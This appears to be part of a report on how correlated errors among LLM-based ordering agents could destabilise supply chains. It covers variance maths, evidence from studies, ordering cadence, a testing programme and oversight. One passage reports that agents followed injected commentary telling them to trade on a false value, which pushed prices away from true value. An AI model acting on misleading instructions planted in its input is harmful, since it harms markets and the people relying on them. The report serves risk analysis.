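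Average cost can hide whether failures happen together. Long and colleagues ran 25-week games with GPT-5 mini, which cost $3,927 on average and $8,644 in the worst of 30 runs. Suppose a firm uses such an agent for 3,000 products, and on average one product in 30 goes as badly as that worst run. If the failures are independent, the firm will have about 100 bad products each season, give or take 20, and can plan for them. If the failures share a trigger, it may have almost none for years and then 2,000 at once, with the same long-run average.

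### Buyers that make the same mistake

Differences between customers normally protect a supplier, because one orders too much in the week that another orders too little. Customers that share a model may lose those differences. Suppose each of N buyers makes an ordering error with variance σ², where the error is the gap between the agent's order and the order a good rule would place in the same position. If the errors of any two buyers have correlation r, the total has N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

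variance of total error = Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ² = Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Independent errors would give Nσ², so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)r.

| Buyers | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 6.0 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 51 | 301 |

If 100 shops each order 10 cases a week, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of five cases, the supplier's total of 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 50. If the correlation between shops' errors is r = 0.3, it is 277. Adding more shops barely reduces the error per shop, which cannot fall below √r × 5, or 2.7 cases. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for AI agents in general and calls it a risk floor.

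Shared errors also make backup suppliers less useful, because agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same inputs, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

### Whether different models make the same errors

Using models from different AI companies may not solve the problem, because research outside supply chains suggests that these models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came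 from different companies.

Such figures are hard to turn into a value of r. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that hard questions can make models fail together even if nothing else connects them, so how much agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the answers were yes, models that guessed 50% on every question, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of ten points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.96.

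Ross and colleagues tested decisions that more closely resemble ordering. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The published variances imply that the remainders had an average correlation of about 0.5 across models. The correlation was higher for models that scored higher on general tests, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 0.5 figure probably overstates how often individual decisions go wrong together, because the remainders include sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, and because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the random variation between individual decisions. The seven models also form only 21 pairs, and these overlap.

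None of these studies covers stock orders, and none of the ordering experiments had several language-model buyers competing at the same tier. The nearest evidence is the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues. After an update that worsened the outlook, three of the four models, from two companies, ordered more extra stock on all ten demand paths than a rule whose buffer matched the expected loss. These models erred in the same direction, but each ran a separate chain, so the experiment can't be used to estimate r, and the 0.3 in the table is only an illustration.

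Buyers can make the same error without imitating one another, because copies of one model can reach the same answer separately. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models facing copies of themselves made much more similar choices than people did, even with no incentive to agree. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. That result is reassuring where agents can watch each other trade, but rival buyers seldom see each other's orders.

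In an ordinary week, differences in stock and past sales should make buyers' orders differ. A public warning gives all buyers the same information to react to, so r, the correlation between their orders, probably rises when supply is tightest.

Agreement among agents does no harm when their shared judgement is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then added commentary to every prompt, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and instructing the agents to trade on the lower figure. With only language models trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in a market of random traders. Part of this result comes from the agents following the instruction. Ordering during a shortage is harder than trading in this market, because the right order for one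 buyer depends on what its rivals order, whereas an asset has the same true value for every trader.

### When a shared model helps

The case for variety is weaker among firms that buy from one another. Long and colleagues got their best results from one trained model running all four tiers, while four separately trained models did worse than an untrained one. Jiang and colleagues also found the lowest total cost when every tier had the stronger model and shared its stock data.

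Long and colleagues describe their training reward in two ways. In their summary, they say it was based on whole-chain cost, as the previous section reported. In their detailed results, they say that basing each tier's reward on its own later costs worked best, and that the published figures come from that version. If the detailed account is right, pooled experience probably mattered more than the reward, and firms could train a common model without agreeing to minimize a common cost.

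Neither experiment included rival buyers. A shared model might help a retailer and its wholesaler anticipate each other but still cause trouble when 100 retailers use it to buy from that wholesaler. Sharing a model does not always help along the chain, either. In the two-firm simulation by Wang and colleagues, separate agents reduced the bullwhip effect, but a single policy did not.

A more accurate shared model can offset the effect of correlated errors, because the total error depends on σ² as well as r. For 100 buyers, the multiplier would be 30.7 if they shared a model with r = 0.3 and 10.9 if they used a mixture of models with r = 0.1. The shared model would match the mixture if its typical error were 40% smaller. Specialized training might achieve that, so a firm should not assume that a mixture of mediocre agents is safer than one good one.

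### Ordering faster than goods can move

Software can send orders instantly and check stock every hour, but trucks and breweries are no faster. In the beer game, instant orders would halve the four-week lead time and cut the target from five weeks of demand to three. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, each tier's gain would fall from 4.1 to 2.6.

Ordering more often is riskier than sending orders faster. If an agent ignores its supply line, the more reviews it makes before its first correction arrives, the smaller its corrections must be to keep its swings from growing.

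| Stock reviews | Lead time | Largest stable correction per review |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 4 weeks | 45% |
| Weekly | 2 weeks | 100% |
| Daily | 4 weeks | 6% |
| Daily | 2 weeks | 12% |

Suppose such an agent makes up 30% of the shortfall at each review. With weekly reviews and a four-week lead time, its swings die away. If the firm runs the same agent daily, it places 28 rounds of corrections before the first one arrives, and the swings grow. They still grow if instant ordering halves the lead time. An agent that counts its whole supply line avoids the problem.

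The forecast's smoothing weight also needs adjusting when the review schedule changes. With daily reviews and a 28-day lead time, the target covers 29 days of demand. If the weight stays at 0.2, the gain formula gives about 50 for daily orders, assuming demand is independent from day to day. The firm would have to cut the weight to about 0.035 to bring the gain back to 4.1. The beer-game experiments let each agent order once per period, so they did not test whether a language model would make these adjustments when its owner changes the schedule.

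### The 2010 flash crash and other unstable dynamics

Automated trading is an example of fast agents reacting to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, citing the official report by US regulators. The American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The paper adds that similar strategies acting on similar signals can create instability by themselves, and that this could become much worse if many apparently different agents run on a few AI models.

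Supply chains have the same feedback and possibly similar strategies, but they move more slowly. A buyer that orders too much on Monday can often cancel on Tuesday, before anything has shipped. The slower pace also delays the evidence of a mistake. In Sterman's beer games, unwanted stock peaked weeks after orders did, so a manager watching only the warehouse would have noticed the excess long after the decisions that caused it.

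An exchange also handles trades in one place and can halt them, as happened briefly during the flash crash. Supply chains run on thousands of separate contracts, and nobody can pause them all. A pause could also do harm. If 100 shops stopped ordering for a week, their supplier would see demand vanish and then receive eight days' orders at once.

Hammond and colleagues discuss several patterns besides feedback loops. They treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to rules. Here the quantities are things like stocks and orders, and if the agents learn, their ordering rules change too. Several agents learning at once may cycle through policies instead of settling on a good one, and chaos can become more common as agents are added. A small change, such as the arrival of a new agent, can abruptly shift the whole system. Agents can also fail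 because their partners no longer behave as they did in training.

Most of that evidence comes from small abstract games with simple learners. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in leading AI systems. For ordering, the most practical risk seems to be that agents will have to deal with unfamiliar partners, because firms will replace their models from time to time.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, or control over when models update. For ordering agents, returning to a fixed rule is better than a pause because it keeps goods moving. Staggered updates are also promising. Suppose 100 shops each sell 10 cases a day, and a new version of their shared model raises every target by three days of demand. If all the shops update on the same day, the supplier receives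 orders for 4,000 cases instead of 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 30 days, it receives orders for 1,100 a day.

### A test programme

A firm can test for most of these problems before an agent places a real order. It should start with the checks that take the least effort, because an agent that fails them needs no further testing.

1. Vary the supply line. Give the agent the same situation many times, changing only the goods on order and the past orders that account for them. Orders should fall as the supply line grows. An agent whose orders stay flat or rise is not ready, as Joo and colleagues' results for Sonnet suggest.
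2. Simulate the whole chain with several kinds of partner, including copies of the agent, other companies' models, a fixed rule and Sterman's rule for human players. Record costs and order variance at every tier. An agent that saves money by raising its partners' costs should not pass on its own savings.
3. Repeat each game often enough to find rare failures. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, 30 runs have only a 26% chance of including such a run, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. At the price per decision that Amar paid, 300 runs of a 36-week game with four tiers would cost less than $50.
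4. Put many buyers at one tier, give them different stocks and the same news, and ration their supply. Subtract the order that a good rule would place in each position, then measure how far the remaining errors correlate. Use single answers, since averages hide randomness that will be present in real orders.
5. Include false alarms and warnings that fade. When the typhoon risk fell to 30%, the rule with the full expected-loss buffer ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day, because it no longer needed so much stock. Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered 0.6, 1.6 and 5.4 units more than normal.
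6. Log failed model calls separately from decisions to order nothing, as Amar recommends. Test the fallback too.
7. Try any limit on order changes against a real jump in demand as well as a panic. A cap of 25% a week takes four weeks to let an order double. It also traps an agent that has ordered nothing, since 25% of zero is zero. A cap in cases, based on recent customer sales, avoids that trap.

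No simulation will include every partner, so the firm should expand the agent's authority in stages. It can first compare the agent's recommendations with its existing system's orders. This catches obvious errors but can't reveal feedback, because the recommendations never change anyone's stock. The agent can then order a small group of products, with a person approving unusual quantities, while similar products stay on the old system for comparison. Before each expansion, the firm should ask its suppliers whether orders have become harder to fill.

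Even a careful pilot can miss correlated errors. With r = 0.3, the combined errors of five buyers have only 2.2 times the variance of independent errors, which a supplier might not notice among its other customers. With 100 buyers, the multiplier is 30.7. A few stable pilots therefore don't show that a full launch will be stable, and a software vendor should repeat the correlation test as it adds customers.

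### Who could see a problem that crosses company boundaries

A buyer can see its own orders but not whether 99 other firms have just placed the same one. The supplier they share can estimate from its own data how closely their orders are correlated, by dividing the variance of total incoming orders by the sum of the variances for each customer. For 100 similar customers, a result of 31 implies an average correlation of 0.3. A heatwave or a holiday also makes orders rise together, so the supplier should compare the result with sales data, or with the period before its customers adopted agents. It still won't know which customers use the same model unless they tell it.

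The company that provides the agents may know that, and could spot a bad update across many buyers and reverse it. But it may not see late deliveries or cancelled orders, and its contracts may forbid it to combine customers' data. It also has a commercial reason not to disclose a fault. If it coordinated rival buyers' orders, it could raise the same competition problems as a central orchestrator.

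Ross and colleagues propose auditing how similarly whole populations of models behave, as well as testing individual models. Finance already has suitable measures, such as one for how strongly investors herd. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, even though supervisors need such records. Recording coordination would be harder in supply chains, which have no central exchange to collect the orders.

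According to Cui and colleagues, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration has required drug manufacturers to report potential shortages since 2012, and it keeps a public database and issues alerts. Those reports cover supply problems, so they would not reveal that hospitals' ordering agents had all started to stockpile. To detect that, a regulator would also need to see many buyers' orders. Alerts might also add to the stockpiling, since an early alert more than doubled the buyer's stockpiling in the simulation by Cui and colleagues.

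Individual firms have little reason to fix the problem alone. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm gains from using the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with a wider variety of models. A large supplier could still use its contracts to ask customers to give notice before changing their ordering model, stagger those changes, and name a person who can confirm an unusual order before production starts.
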